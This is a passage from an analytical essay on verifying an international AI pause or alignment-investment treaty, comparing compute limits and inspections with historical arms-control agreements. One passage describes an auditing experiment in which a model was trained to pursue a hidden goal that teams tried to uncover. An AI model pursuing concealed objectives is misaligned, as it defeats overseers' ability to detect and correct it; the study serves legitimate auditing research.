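Scher, Abecassis (the critic of mutual sabotage) and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote the most detailed draft of a stricter agreement, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would stop making general AI more capable until they knew how to do so safely, which might take decades. People could keep using today's AI systems.

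The central obligation is a limit on training. Members would have to report any training run above 10²² operations, and runs above 10²⁴ would be illegal. The upper limit is a hundredth of the threshold in California's SB 53 and only about three times what OpenAI used to train GPT-3, a model from 2020. Under this limit, no company could train a successor to the current leading models.

To enforce the limit, each member would move its AI chips into declared data centres, where inspectors could monitor them. Outside those centres, nobody would be allowed to keep more computing power in one place than 16 H100 chips provide. Nvidia released the H100 in 2022, and 16 of them cost about half a million dollars in 2025.

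In training, an H100 performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so sixteen of them would take about 18 days to perform 10²² operations and about five years to perform 10²⁴. Under the two limits, a small laboratory could therefore do modest experiments without inspectors, but it could not realistically break the main limit.

That protection weakens if researchers find more efficient ways to train AI models. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. Four more years at that pace would make training 64 times as efficient, so a legal run of 10²⁴ operations could achieve what takes 6.4 × 10²⁵ today. Scher and colleagues therefore also want to ban research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the agreement harder to verify. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people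 have the relevant skills, and hope the ban would barely affect other fields.

If a member seemed to be cheating, others could demand an inspection. States that stayed outside the coalition would lose access to its AI infrastructure and could face sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, members could sabotage a dangerous project or destroy its hardware by force. The draft keeps MAIM's threat but ties it to the kind of early sign that Abecassis prefers, such as a large group of undeclared chips.

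Scher and colleagues believe their proposed agreement would be technically feasible if states adopted it now. They concede that new methods of building AI could undermine it, and that the political will to adopt it does not exist. They suggest introducing it in stages as support grows, but warn that delay makes the task harder because chips spread and the supply chain becomes less concentrated.

Critics of compute limits argue that training compute is a poor guide to danger. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, holds that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, adds that developers can now improve results by letting a finished model work longer on each problem. A limit on training does not cover the compute this uses, though monitoring declared data centres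 would reveal some of it.

Both objections are serious for a law that permits most development and tries to stop only the dangerous part, but they matter less for a limit this low, which would stop nearly all frontier training whatever its risk. The limit would also stop a great deal of harmless work, and perhaps some useful alignment research. If Amodei is right that the models of 2023 were too weak to make a slowdown worthwhile, a halt of several decades could leave researchers studying systems that do not yet have the most dangerous faults.

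### A long pause with open research

The AI Futures Project, whose estimates Gan used, published its own proposal, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in July 2026. Under the plan, states would declare their compute, auditors would check the data centres, and researchers would work in the open. It too includes a long pause.

Open research would make some kinds of cheating easier to detect. If laboratories normally published their work, outsiders would notice when a group of researchers suddenly stopped publishing. Outside scientists could also judge from the published work whether a project was really about alignment, which they can rarely do from a title or a budget line.

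But openness would remove much of the leader's protection. If everyone could read the leader's research, the follower would soon know nearly as much, and a breakout would depend mainly on who had more chips. An accurate count of compute would therefore matter more under this plan than under an agreement between secretive laboratories. Open research would also help states that had not joined.

That count matters even more in a long pause. Gan's example held for less than 19 months, largely because both states kept adding chips. A pause of many years would need slower growth in the number of chips or much cheaper monitoring. Declaring compute lets states limit that growth, since they cannot agree on a ceiling without knowing how many chips each already has.

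The same applies to the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose. The treaty would also keep the leader from using a pause to add computing power and restart even faster, as Gan's leader does.

### What inspectors can see

Large data centres are the easiest thing to check. An H100 chip, with its share of servers and cooling, draws about 1.4 kilowatts, so a site with 100,000 of them needs about 140 megawatts, which is more than 100,000 American homes use. It also needs large buildings, power lines and cooling equipment. Epoch AI already tracks the biggest sites using satellite images and public documents, so it doesn't need permission to enter them.

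From outside, a data centre that trains AI can look much like one that stores photographs or serves customers. Smaller sites are harder to find, and developers can spread a training run over several of them. Satellite images can help inspectors decide where to go, but they cannot prove that a country has no other chips.

To know that, inspectors have to count the chips themselves. New chips are easier to count than old ones because few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's leading AI chips, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing them. Inspectors could record each chip at the factory and follow it to a declared data centre.

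The chips already sold are a bigger problem. Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If those 140,000 were all H100s working together, they could reach the limit of 10²⁴ operations in about five hours and California's threshold of 10²⁶ in three weeks. A count that missed even one year's smuggled chips would therefore be far too inaccurate for the treaty. The treaty's plan to gather chips into declared centres addresses this only if states hand over the chips they are not supposed to have.

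The more of its own chips China makes, the less inspectors could learn about its stock from foreign sales records. They would then need access to Chinese factories, and China would presumably ask for the same access to factories that supply the United States. Bessent says that Chinese companies have ordered few of the H200 chips they are allowed to buy, as China tries to build its own, though he thinks it is probably many years behind.

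Once inspectors have located the chips, they still need to find out what the chips are being used for. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed that each chip occasionally store a snapshot of the model it is working on, and that developers keep a record of how they trained every model. Inspectors would later choose chips at random and check that their snapshots match the records, including by repeating parts of the training.

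Random checks are powerful even in a huge country-wide stock. Suppose a developer secretly uses 1 per cent of the declared chips for a forbidden run. If inspectors check *n* chips at random, the chance that at least one was part of the run is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

which is 95 per cent for 300 chips. To reach the 32 per cent chance that deters a breakout in Gan's example, inspectors would need to check only 39. The total number of chips hardly matters. If the secret run used 0.1 per cent of them, inspectors would need about 3,000 checks for the same 95 per cent.

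The calculation assumes that the snapshots are genuine, that every chip is on the list, and that inspectors can recognise a forbidden training run. Recognising one has become harder because much of modern training uses reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and then learns from them. While it is producing those answers, the chips are doing much the same thing as when they serve customers.

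Relying on a single method would be unwise, because a state that defeated one might still fail to defeat another. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) identifies six largely independent methods for checking large-scale development. One uses security features inside the chips, two use separate devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example by protecting whistleblowers. But Baker and colleagues caution that engineers have yet to build or properly test many of the devices.

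*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report by Harack, Trager and colleagues for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, explains that states may be able to reach an agreement only if they can check compliance with it. If the two governments do not start developing the verification devices until they want a treaty, they may have to choose between signing one they cannot verify and letting the race continue for another year or more.

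Research is much harder to monitor than chips because a new training method may begin with a conversation and a few small experiments that need no large data centre. Inspectors could interview researchers, read their papers, and offer rewards and protection to those who report violations. Scher and colleagues estimate that there are only some tens of thousands of relevant people, so monitoring them is not hopeless. A secret programme would need enough good researchers to make progress, and any of them might reveal it.

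This method has two weaknesses. Researchers may fear their own government far more than a foreign inspector, particularly in an authoritarian state. And as AI systems take over more of the research, a secret programme needs fewer people, so inspectors have fewer potential witnesses. Records of what the AI systems did could partly replace those witnesses, but only if the systems ran on computers that inspectors already monitor.

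### Checking investment in alignment

A duty to invest in alignment would be the hardest obligation to verify, because inspectors would have to judge whether useful work had been done.

The most obvious method is to check declared compute shares. Suppose a treaty requires a developer to spend 15 per cent of its compute on alignment, as in Gan's example of a tripled safety share, and the developer spends only 10 per cent. Inspectors could sample random hours of chip use from the logs and classify each by purpose. With 100 samples, their estimate would usually fall within about seven percentage points of the true share, which is too wide a margin to prove a breach. Taking 400 samples would narrow the margin to about 3.5 points, and inspectors would probably detect the shortfall.

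Taking more samples would not correct classification errors. Dean and Larsen thought that a good scheme might still misclassify about 6 per cent, which is more than the whole shortfall in this example. A treaty would also need a definition of safety work that applied to both countries, whose governments did not use the same name for AI in September. American developers might count filters against misuse as safety work, while Chinese developers, whose government mostly regulates content, might count the removal of political material.

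Equal shares would also mean very unequal amounts of research. If one state had a million chips and the other 200,000, a 15 per cent rule would assign 150,000 chips to alignment in the first and 30,000 in the second. To match the first, as in the longer version of Gan's pause, the second state would have to devote 75 per cent of its chips to alignment. It almost certainly would not accept that in normal competition, but it might during a pause, because capability research has stopped and many of its chips are free.

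Published results offer better evidence of quality, because scientists from the other state could repeat some of the experiments and see whether the findings held up. The scientists would also benefit from the findings, although Stafford and colleagues' model gives some reason for caution about sharing small improvements during a race.

Publications are weaker evidence of how much a state is investing now. A developer could save up findings and release them slowly while its researchers worked on something else. A rule that rewarded publishable successes would also push researchers towards easy problems. Some findings would be too dangerous to publish because they would help someone remove a model's safeguards.

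Outside auditors could test whether a developer's alignment methods work. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) describe an experiment at Anthropic in which they trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it without telling them what it was. Three teams succeeded. A treaty body could set the same kind of exercise for developers in both countries. A company that had neglected alignment would struggle to find the hidden goal, however much compute it had reported, and inspectors could demonstrate that failure much more easily than they could show that its research was poor in general.

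A test like this measures skill at finding planted faults, and real faults may be subtler. A developer might also train a small team to pass the test without applying the same methods to its best model. So the test could reveal that a state was doing almost nothing, but it could not confirm that a state was doing enough.

The fourth team in the experiment failed. Unlike the others, it could only use the model as a customer would, without access to its inner workings or training data. Auditors from a rival state would want the kind of access the successful teams had, and a government would be very reluctant to grant it.

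Compute records are the most practical of the three methods as a basis for a legal duty, because inspectors could at least use them to catch a state that has set aside almost no chips for alignment. The two governments could also use shared results and planted-fault exercises to build confidence, without treating a disappointing result as a breach. A state could still relabel a good deal of other work as alignment, but that may be acceptable, since a state gains only slowly by underspending.

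### What inspections give away

Coe and Vaynman (2020) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that a problem with inspections explains why states seldom limit their weapons. A state will not restrain itself unless it can see enough of its rival's activity to be confident that the rival is doing the same. But if an inspection reveals too much about a state, its rival can use what it learns to attack more effectively or exploit a weakness. An agreement is possible only if some level of openness is enough to reassure one side and still safe for the other.

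There may be no level of inspection that detects cheating without endangering the state under inspection. On a scale from 0, where inspectors see nothing, to 100, where they see everything, detecting cheating might require 60, while anything above 40 endangers the inspected state. The two states would then not agree, even if neither planned to cheat and both would be better off without an arms race. Coe and Vaynman find evidence for this in Iraq's weapons programmes after the Gulf War, in great-power rivalry between the world wars and in the Cold War. By their estimate, those cases account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over two centuries.

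For AI, the danger differs from one inspection to the next.

| What inspectors examine | What they may learn | How a hostile state could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Large data centres | Location, layout and power supply | To plan sabotage or an air strike |
| Chip stocks | Total computing power | To judge whether it would win a race |
| Use of chips | How a developer trains its models | To copy the methods |
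| Research | Who the best researchers are and what they are trying | To recruit them or spy on them |
| Alignment of a model | How the model works and where it fails | To steal it or trigger its faults |

The location of a large data centre is usually known already, so confirming it through an inspection reveals little. Detailed plans of its power supply are more sensitive if a rival has threatened sabotage, as MAIM proposes, because they could help the rival carry it out. A threat meant to push states towards inspections could therefore give them a reason to refuse.

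Checking a model directly is far more dangerous to the state that allows it. Inspectors can count missiles without being able to take any, but a model is a set of numbers that somebody could copy, giving a rival a working version of the most valuable product of years of research. The overlap between civilian and military AI adds to the danger, and it led Vaynman and Volpe to place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control.

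Engineers may be able to loosen this constraint by building inspections that reveal only the answer to an agreed question. For instance, the developer's data and model could stay on a sealed group of computers in its own country. Experts from both sides would examine the computers beforehand. The computers would then repeat part of a declared training run and report only whether it matched the record. In the example, an inspection that scored 60 for what it exposed might then score 30 and still detect cheating.

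Each side would still have to trust the sealed computers. The inspected state would fear that its rival had hidden something in them to steal the model, and the rival would fear that someone had altered them to approve any input. Building them jointly from randomly chosen parts would help. Even then, they could only run checks precise enough to program, such as whether a run exceeded 10²⁴ operations. Judging the quality of alignment research would still require people who could see the work.

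A state loses much less if a rival learns its alignment methods, which make AI controllable, than if the rival learns how to make AI more powerful, and it may even gain if the rival's systems become safer. The two governments could therefore begin by comparing tests, as Bessent expects, and by trying them on older models or on ones whose weights anybody can download. Each would learn something about the other's competence in alignment without getting access to its best model, but neither would learn whether the other used those tests on the systems it kept private.

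## What arms races and arms control show

Proposals to pause or inspect AI development depend on guesses about how rival states would behave, and the best evidence comes from twentieth-century arms races. None of those weapons was much like AI, so each case is useful for some questions and misleading for others.

### Racing after the rival has stopped

The United States began work on an atomic bomb because it feared that Germany would build one first. German chemists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and in August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Franklin Roosevelt that fission could lead to extremely powerful bombs. But by 1942 the German army had concluded that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, and it passed the research to a civilian council. Germany spent about a thousandth of the roughly 2 billion dollars that the United States spent on its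 bomb programme, the Manhattan Project.

The Americans got firm evidence of this in November 1944, when an intelligence mission called Alsos captured a German physicist's papers in Strasbourg. Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's scientific head, recounts in his 1947 book *Alsos* that the papers convinced him Germany had no bomb and could not build one soon. The Manhattan Project did not slow down. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist in its British team, resigned that December because he had joined only to deter a German bomb, but almost everyone else stayed. The first test took place in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered.

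By then, the United States had other reasons to continue the Manhattan Project. It was still at war with Japan, it had already spent most of the money, and some officials were thinking about the Soviet Union. Supporters of fast AI development often justify it by pointing to China, but if China stopped, the work might continue for other reasons, as the Manhattan Project did. AI developers don't have a war to win, but unlike the Manhattan Project, they have paying customers.

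In 1946, under the Baruch Plan, the United States offered to put atomic energy under an international agency and to give up its bombs once inspections were working. Soviet negotiators wanted the bombs banned first, and the two sides reached no agreement. The Soviet Union tested its first device in August 1949, ending a four-year American monopoly on the bomb. The device closely followed the Nagasaki design, which spies had passed to Moscow.

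This failure counts against Anthropic's claim that talks with China have the best prospects when the United States is far ahead, because the American lead in nuclear weapons was never larger than in 1946. One failed negotiation with Stalin cannot settle the question, but later history points the same way. The first agreement to limit long-range missile launchers came only in 1972, after the Soviet Union had overtaken the United States in land-based launchers.

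### The missile gap

In August 1958 American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 100 intercontinental missiles ready in 1960 and perhaps 500 in 1961 or 1962. In September 1961 they put the number of Soviet launchers at 10 to 25, when the true number was about four.

The first estimate was high partly because it reflected what Soviet industry could build rather than what it had built. The first Soviet intercontinental missile was so cumbersome that the government deployed very few and waited for a better one. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, hid this weakness by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force, which stood to receive more missiles, produced some of the highest estimates. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960.

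Satellite photographs, which the United States first obtained in August 1960, did most to correct the mistake. But the new Kennedy administration had already expanded its missile programmes, and it went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles even though it knew the Soviet Union was not ahead. In *Politics and Force Levels* (1980), the historian Desmond Ball traces that number largely to bargaining with the Air Force and Congress. Khrushchev tried to offset some of the American lead by putting shorter-range missiles in Cuba in 1962, and the Soviet Union then built more than 1,500 intercontinental ones.

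Governments judging a rival's AI are similarly tempted to assume that the rival is doing what it could do. China has the talent and industry for a crash programme to build superintelligence, but that doesn't show it has started one. Rendall and colleagues compare technology companies' lobbying today to past cases in which groups with inside information and an interest in competition exaggerated foreign threats. The Air Force of the late 1950s fits that description.

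Rendall and colleagues describe AI as a technology that "escapes easy counting", and they consider current assessments of its capabilities imprecise and often wrong. Satellites can find large data centres, as they once found missile launch sites. A launch site revealed most of what mattered about a missile force, but a photograph of a data centre shows nothing about how capable its models are. AI is easier to judge than Soviet missiles were in one respect, because anyone can test a rival's public models.

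### A pause that ended in a surprise

In November 1958, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons while they negotiated a ban in Geneva. The pause lasted almost three years, although no treaty bound them to it.

On 10 July 1961 Khrushchev told his nuclear scientists that tests would resume that autumn, as the physicist Andrei Sakharov recalls in his memoirs. The Soviet government announced the decision on 30 August and exploded a bomb two days later. It carried out more than 50 tests in about two months, including one of some 50 megatons, the largest explosion people have ever caused.

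The United States managed a small underground test within two weeks but did not resume testing in the atmosphere until April 1962. Part of the delay was political, since Kennedy hesitated for months. He also explained in a speech in March 1962 that a free society could not keep its best scientists preparing for an experiment that might never happen. He said the country now knew enough "never to offer again an uninspected moratorium".

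Inspections might not have helped, though. Inspectors looking for secret explosions would have found none, because the Soviet Union prepared in laboratories and then resumed testing openly. During an AI pause, a state could likewise collect data, design its next model and stockpile chips without breaking the rules, then start training as soon as it left the agreement. In Gan's model, a state that needed even two months to restart would be badly exposed.

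AI laboratories might stay ready more easily than weapons laboratories did, because their staff would still have products to run and safety research to do. The other state might also take longer to notice a training run, which doesn't produce the kind of signal that let instruments around the world detect the Soviet explosions.

The three governments did agree in 1963 on a partial ban, which covered tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Each side could detect these from outside. Underground tests were harder to tell from earthquakes, so a complete ban would have required visits to suspicious sites. The United States had come down to seven visits a year and the Soviet Union had offered up to three, but they never agreed on a number. Both superpowers then carried out more tests underground than they had carried out in total before the treaty.

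### Limits that moved the competition

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all planning enormous battleships that they could hardly afford. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 stopped most of this construction and capped the total battleship tonnage of five navies. It also limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, but did not limit the number of cruisers.

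| Country | Battleships and battlecruisers, 1922 (tons) | Aircraft carriers, 1922 (tons) | Cruisers with 8-inch guns, 1922 | Cruisers with 8-inch guns, 1930 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 | No limit | 18 |
| Britain | 525,000 | 135,000 | No limit | 15 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 | No limit | 12 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 | No limit | No agreement |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 | No limit | No agreement |

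Most earlier cruisers had been considerably smaller. Navies now treated the maximum as the standard, and by 1930 the three largest had built or authorised about 50 cruisers with 8-inch guns. A conference in 1927 failed to stop this. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 limited cruiser numbers, but France and Italy would not accept those limits.

Several navies also cheated on size. No inspectors checked the ships, so violations were discovered by luck. In 1936 an explosion forced the Italian cruiser *Gorizia* into the British dockyard at Gibraltar, where engineers could see that it was well over the 10,000-ton limit.

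The system ended because Japan withdrew, not because states cheated. Japan had wanted 70 per cent of the American battleship tonnage but settled for 60 after American codebreakers read Tokyo's instructions to its negotiators and learned that it would accept the lower figure. Many Japanese officers considered the ratio dangerous and humiliating. In December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936. The following year it laid down the *Yamato*, a battleship almost twice the size the treaty had allowed.

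The treaty still prevented a battleship race for more than a decade and saved its members a lot of money. Its history suggests that a limit on AI training would work for a time and push developers towards whatever it left out, such as longer use of finished models. Developers can make that shift far faster than a navy can build cruisers, so the parties to an AI agreement could not take eight years to close a gap.

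Freezing the number of chips would fix China's total well below the American one, and a later Chinese government might resent that as Japan's navy resented the 60 per cent ratio. Equal totals would be easier for China to accept, but the United States would have to give up its main advantage.

### Cheating when nobody inspects

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. It has no inspectors. A state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

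The Soviet Union helped draft the convention and then expanded its own programme. In the early 1970s it created Biopreparat, which developed weapons under cover of civilian drug and vaccine research. Ken Alibek, who became its deputy head, writes in *Biohazard* (1999) that the whole programme employed about 60,000 people at its height. By his account, a plant he ran in Kazakhstan could have produced 300 tonnes of anthrax in about eight months in wartime. Defectors may exaggerate, but *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), a history by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, also describes an effort far larger than any other country's.

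The first strong clue that the Soviet Union was breaking the Biological Weapons Convention came in April 1979, when anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The United States accused the Soviet Union of a breach, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some American scientists found that explanation plausible. The scale of the weapons programme became clear only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted in 1992 that the programme had continued in breach of the convention.

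The history of the Soviet biological weapons program is discouraging for plans to verify an AI agreement through whistleblowers. Tens of thousands of people worked in the program, and for about 15 years none of them gave a Western government a full account. AI researchers in China and the United States are easier to reach than scientists in closed Soviet towns were, because they publish papers and change employers. But a government that took over an AI project could make its researchers much harder to reach.

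The case also weakens the hope that a state will hold back from a technology because it endangers the state itself. The Soviet Union kept developing biological weapons even though it had signed a ban, its chief rival had renounced them in 1969, and a leak had killed dozens of Soviet citizens. One reason was mistrust. Alibek writes that he believed the United States had a secret programme too, until he toured American sites in December 1991 and found none. Earlier inspections of American laboratories might have eased some of that suspicion, but they could not have removed the other motives for building the weapons.

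Governments later tried to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. In 2001 the United States rejected the draft, partly because inspectors might expose the secrets of its biotechnology companies. AI companies have even more to protect and would raise the same objection.

### Inspectors at the factory gate

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, signed in December 1987, banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By the deadline of 1 June 1991, the two sides had destroyed 2,692 missiles, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance*. International Information Programs, a US government publisher, records that the Soviet Union gave up 1,846 and the United States 846. The Soviet Union, which had more of these missiles, was therefore willing to accept much deeper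 cuts than its rival.

The hardest verification problem was a missile factory in the closed Soviet city of Votkinsk. The treaty banned one of its missiles, the SS-20, but allowed it to keep assembling the longer-range SS-25. The two had similar first stages and were shipped in similar canisters, and their second stages differed in length by only 20 centimetres. According to *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, a chapter in a history of the treaty's inspections, up to 30 Americans could live beside the plant and watch its gates day and night for up to 13 years. They weighed, measured and scanned any railway car large enough to hold a banned missile, and eight times a year they could have a canister of their choice opened. Soviet inspectors had similar rights at a former rocket-motor plant in Utah, but could not have canisters opened.

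Even the opened canisters alone would have been a strong deterrent. If one canister in ten had held a banned missile, the chance of finding at least one in a year would have been about

1 − 0.9⁸ = 57 per cent,

compared with the 32 per cent that deters a breakout in Gan's example. The inspectors never entered the plant, so they could check the treaty without learning how the Soviet Union built its missiles. That avoided the trade-off between detection and secrecy that Coe and Vaynman describe. An AI agreement has no obvious equivalent of the factory gate, because a finished model can leave a data centre through a cable.

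### How the INF Treaty ended

The right to monitor the gates of missile plants under the INF Treaty expired in 2001. Russia probably began developing a banned cruise missile, the 9M729, by the middle of that decade, so its violation was not a case of on-site inspectors missing something.

The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* explains how Russia took advantage of a gap in the rules on testing. Russia first fired the missile well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for missiles meant for ships or aircraft. It then fired the same missile less than 500 kilometres from a mobile launcher. Either kind of test could look legal, but together they helped Russia develop a mobile missile with a banned range.

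American intelligence had noticed suspicious activity by 2008. The United States raised the matter with Russia in 2013, accused it publicly in 2014 and left the treaty in August 2019. Russia denied the accusation, saying the missile could fly less than 480 kilometres, and made accusations of its own about American launchers in Romania. Weeks before the United States gave notice of withdrawal, Russia offered to display the missile, but American officials replied that a static display would not show how far it could fly.

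In Gan's game, a state that detects a breakout in time responds at once, but 11 years passed between the first suspicions of a Russian violation and the American withdrawal from the treaty. James Mattis, the US defence secretary, told Congress in 2017 that the violation would not give Russia a significant military advantage, which helps explain why his predecessors had tolerated it. States would probably be as slow to respond to a breach of a duty to invest in alignment. Trump had a further reason to leave, because China had never joined the treaty and had built many missiles of the type it banned. A US–Chinese agreement on AI could likewise lose support if developers in other countries caught up.

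### Counting warheads

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 and its successor, New START, covered long-range weapons. New START, which took effect in February 2011, limited the United States and Russia each to 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers and 1,550 deployed warheads. Each bomber counted as one warhead, however many it could carry.

The Arms Control Association reported in 2011 that, under New START, the United States and Russia told each other for the first time how many warheads their missiles carried. At the start of an inspection, the host declared the number of warheads on every missile at the base. The inspectors then picked one missile and counted. They could do this up to ten times a year, so a false declaration always carried some risk of being caught. In 2011 each side carried out all 18 inspections that the treaty allowed, counting every type, according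 to *New START Treaty Implementation Update*.

Monitoring at Votkinsk had continued under START but ended before New START. Under the new treaty, Russia only had to give 48 hours' notice before a missile left the plant, so that American satellites could watch. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START*, this notice and the other verification measures were enough to detect any militarily significant breach.

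Russia refused inspections from 2022 and stopped sharing data in 2023, and the United States then withheld its own data. This left the United States to monitor Russia's compliance by satellite alone. The US State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) still expressed high confidence that Russia did not go far above the treaty's limits in 2024, but could not rule out that Russia had exceeded the warhead limit by a small number at times.

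A few extra warheads hardly matter when each side has 1,550, but a small error in counting chips could matter far more under a training limit as low as the one in MIRI's draft treaty. Such an agreement would therefore need either more intrusive inspections than nuclear treaties did or a limit that leaves more room for error.

New START expired on 5 February 2026. Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* that President Vladimir Putin had proposed keeping to its limits informally for a year, but the United States never formally answered. Russia said it would respect the limits for as long as the United States did. American officials wanted a new treaty that also covered Russia's short-range weapons and China's growing arsenal. China refused to join disarmament talks and said the United States and Russia, which have larger arsenals, should cut first.

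In Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump, Xi and Putin declared that a nuclear war must never be fought and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. They set no timetable and announced no arms control talks, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). No treaty now limits the long-range nuclear weapons of the United States or Russia.

The table gives the latest figures collected by Lewis (2026), in *The 700 Club*.

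| Country | Deployed long-range missiles and bombers | Nuclear warheads |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 659 (2022) | 3,748 (2023) |
| Russia | 540 (2022) | About 4,600 (2026) |
| China | About 492 (2025) | More than 600 (2026) |

Lewis proposes that each of the three countries simply pledge to stay at or below 700 missiles and bombers. All three are already under that number, and they can count each other's launchers by satellite, so the pledge would need no inspections. It would not limit warheads. Limiting warheads would require inspections beyond any that China has accepted. If China won't let inspectors count its warheads, it seems unlikely to let them examine its AI models.

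### Whether AI is an arms race at all

Some researchers reject the comparison with arms races altogether. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), the defence analyst Paul Scharre argued that an arms race means unusually fast growth in military forces or spending, and that no country was spending on military AI at such a rate. He saw AI as a general-purpose technology, closer to electricity than to a missile. Giving up a missile has little effect outside the military, but a state that gives up more capable AI also loses the medicines, software and economic growth it could bring. Agreements to limit AI are therefore likely to be harder to reach than agreements to limit missiles.

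The researcher Katja Grace made a different objection in *AI Is Not an Arms Race*, a 2023 *Time* article. She argued that the winner of an arms race ends up safer than the loser, but the winner of an AI race may lose control of what it has built. She compared an AI race to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore, where everyone can get across by walking carefully but anyone who sprints may drown them all.

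The reply is that states may still race even when racing endangers them. The game tables used to describe arms races depend on how each state ranks the outcomes, so they can apply to AI as well as to missiles. Scharre himself warned that fear of falling behind could lead armies to deploy AI they had not properly tested. Rendall and colleagues count two of the three main dangers of an AI race, being overtaken and provoking a war, as familiar from earlier arms races, and only the third, loss of control, as new.

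AI's commercial value may increase the competitive pressure. During the missile gap, two governments competed, and contractors built what those governments ordered. AI companies also compete with each other within each country, so an understanding between Washington and Beijing would not remove every reason to hurry.

Loss of control has one small precedent, in the Manhattan Project. In 1942 its physicists worried that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, later told the novelist Pearl Buck that he would have stopped if the chance of this had been above about three in a million. The physicists could calculate that such a fire would not sustain itself, but AI developers have no comparable calculation. Roussel and colleagues assume a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, which is 50,000 times Compton's limit.

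Grace's argument is strongest if both governments believe in the danger. American and Soviet leaders came to believe in the danger of nuclear war. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev declared in 1985 that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", two years before they signed the INF Treaty. The leaders in Shenzhen repeated those words, but the United States and China have made no such statement about a race to superintelligence.

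Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful about verification. They argue that a project to build superintelligence would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI and separate from the wider economy, the conditions under which inspections have worked in the past. The Votkinsk plant met both conditions because it made missiles for a single customer, while the Soviet biological weapons programme met neither because it was hidden inside a drug industry. Frontier AI currently looks more like the biological weapons programme, since the companies closest to superintelligence also sell AI to the public and use the same chips for both. Governments could change that by confining the largest training runs to a few declared sites.

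Even in the worst years of the Cold War, some cooperation did not depend on inspections. Rendall and colleagues point out that the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. A safer Soviet arsenal made Americans safer too, and the devices did not make Soviet bombs more powerful. Sharing alignment methods is riskier, because some of them also make a rival's models more useful.

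## What agreements to pay for safety show

Most arms treaties restrict what states may build, whereas a pact on alignment investment would require them to spend money, which makes cheating less profitable but harder to prove. Governments have made agreements of this kind on bank capital, military budgets and the ozone layer.

### Why banks needed a common rule

A bank funds its loans with borrowed money, mostly from depositors, and with its owners' money, called capital. Suppose a bank has lent $100 billion, using $92 billion from depositors and $8 billion of capital. If its customers fail to repay $5 billion, the owners bear the loss and the bank can still repay its depositors. If it had only $3 billion of capital, it could not repay them all, and its failure might bring down other banks, including foreign ones.

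Capital costs a bank more than deposits because the owners take the first losses and so expect a higher return. If owners want 15 per cent a year and depositors want 5, a bank with 8 per cent capital has to earn 5.8 per cent on its loans. A bank with 3 per cent capital has to earn only 5.3 per cent, so it can undercut the safer bank by half a percentage point. The gap shrinks if owners accept a lower return from a safer bank.

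American regulators wanted their banks to hold more capital after the Latin American debt crisis of the early 1980s. In January 1986 they proposed a rule that tied each bank's capital to the risks it took. American banks objected that the rule would put them at a disadvantage (Tamura 2005, *Preference Formation, Negotiations and Implementation*). Their most worrying competitors were Japanese banks, which held little capital and made more than a third of the world's international loans.

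The regulators decided that their own banks would not accept the rule unless foreign banks faced something similar. They had already tried the Basel Committee, where banking supervisors from the leading economies meet, and found it slow. So they turned to the Bank of England, which was dealing with Japanese competition in London. The United States and Britain announced a joint standard in January 1987. The president of the Bank of Boston complained that it left out Japan, the home of seven of the world's ten largest banks.

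Japanese bankers thought the real purpose of the Basel Accord, an international agreement on bank capital, was to slow their banks' growth. But they feared losing access to New York and London, so they bargained over the terms. Their banks owned shares in other companies that had risen far above the purchase price, and the bankers wanted these paper gains to count as capital. The final agreement, reached in July 1988, let banks count 45 per cent of the gains.

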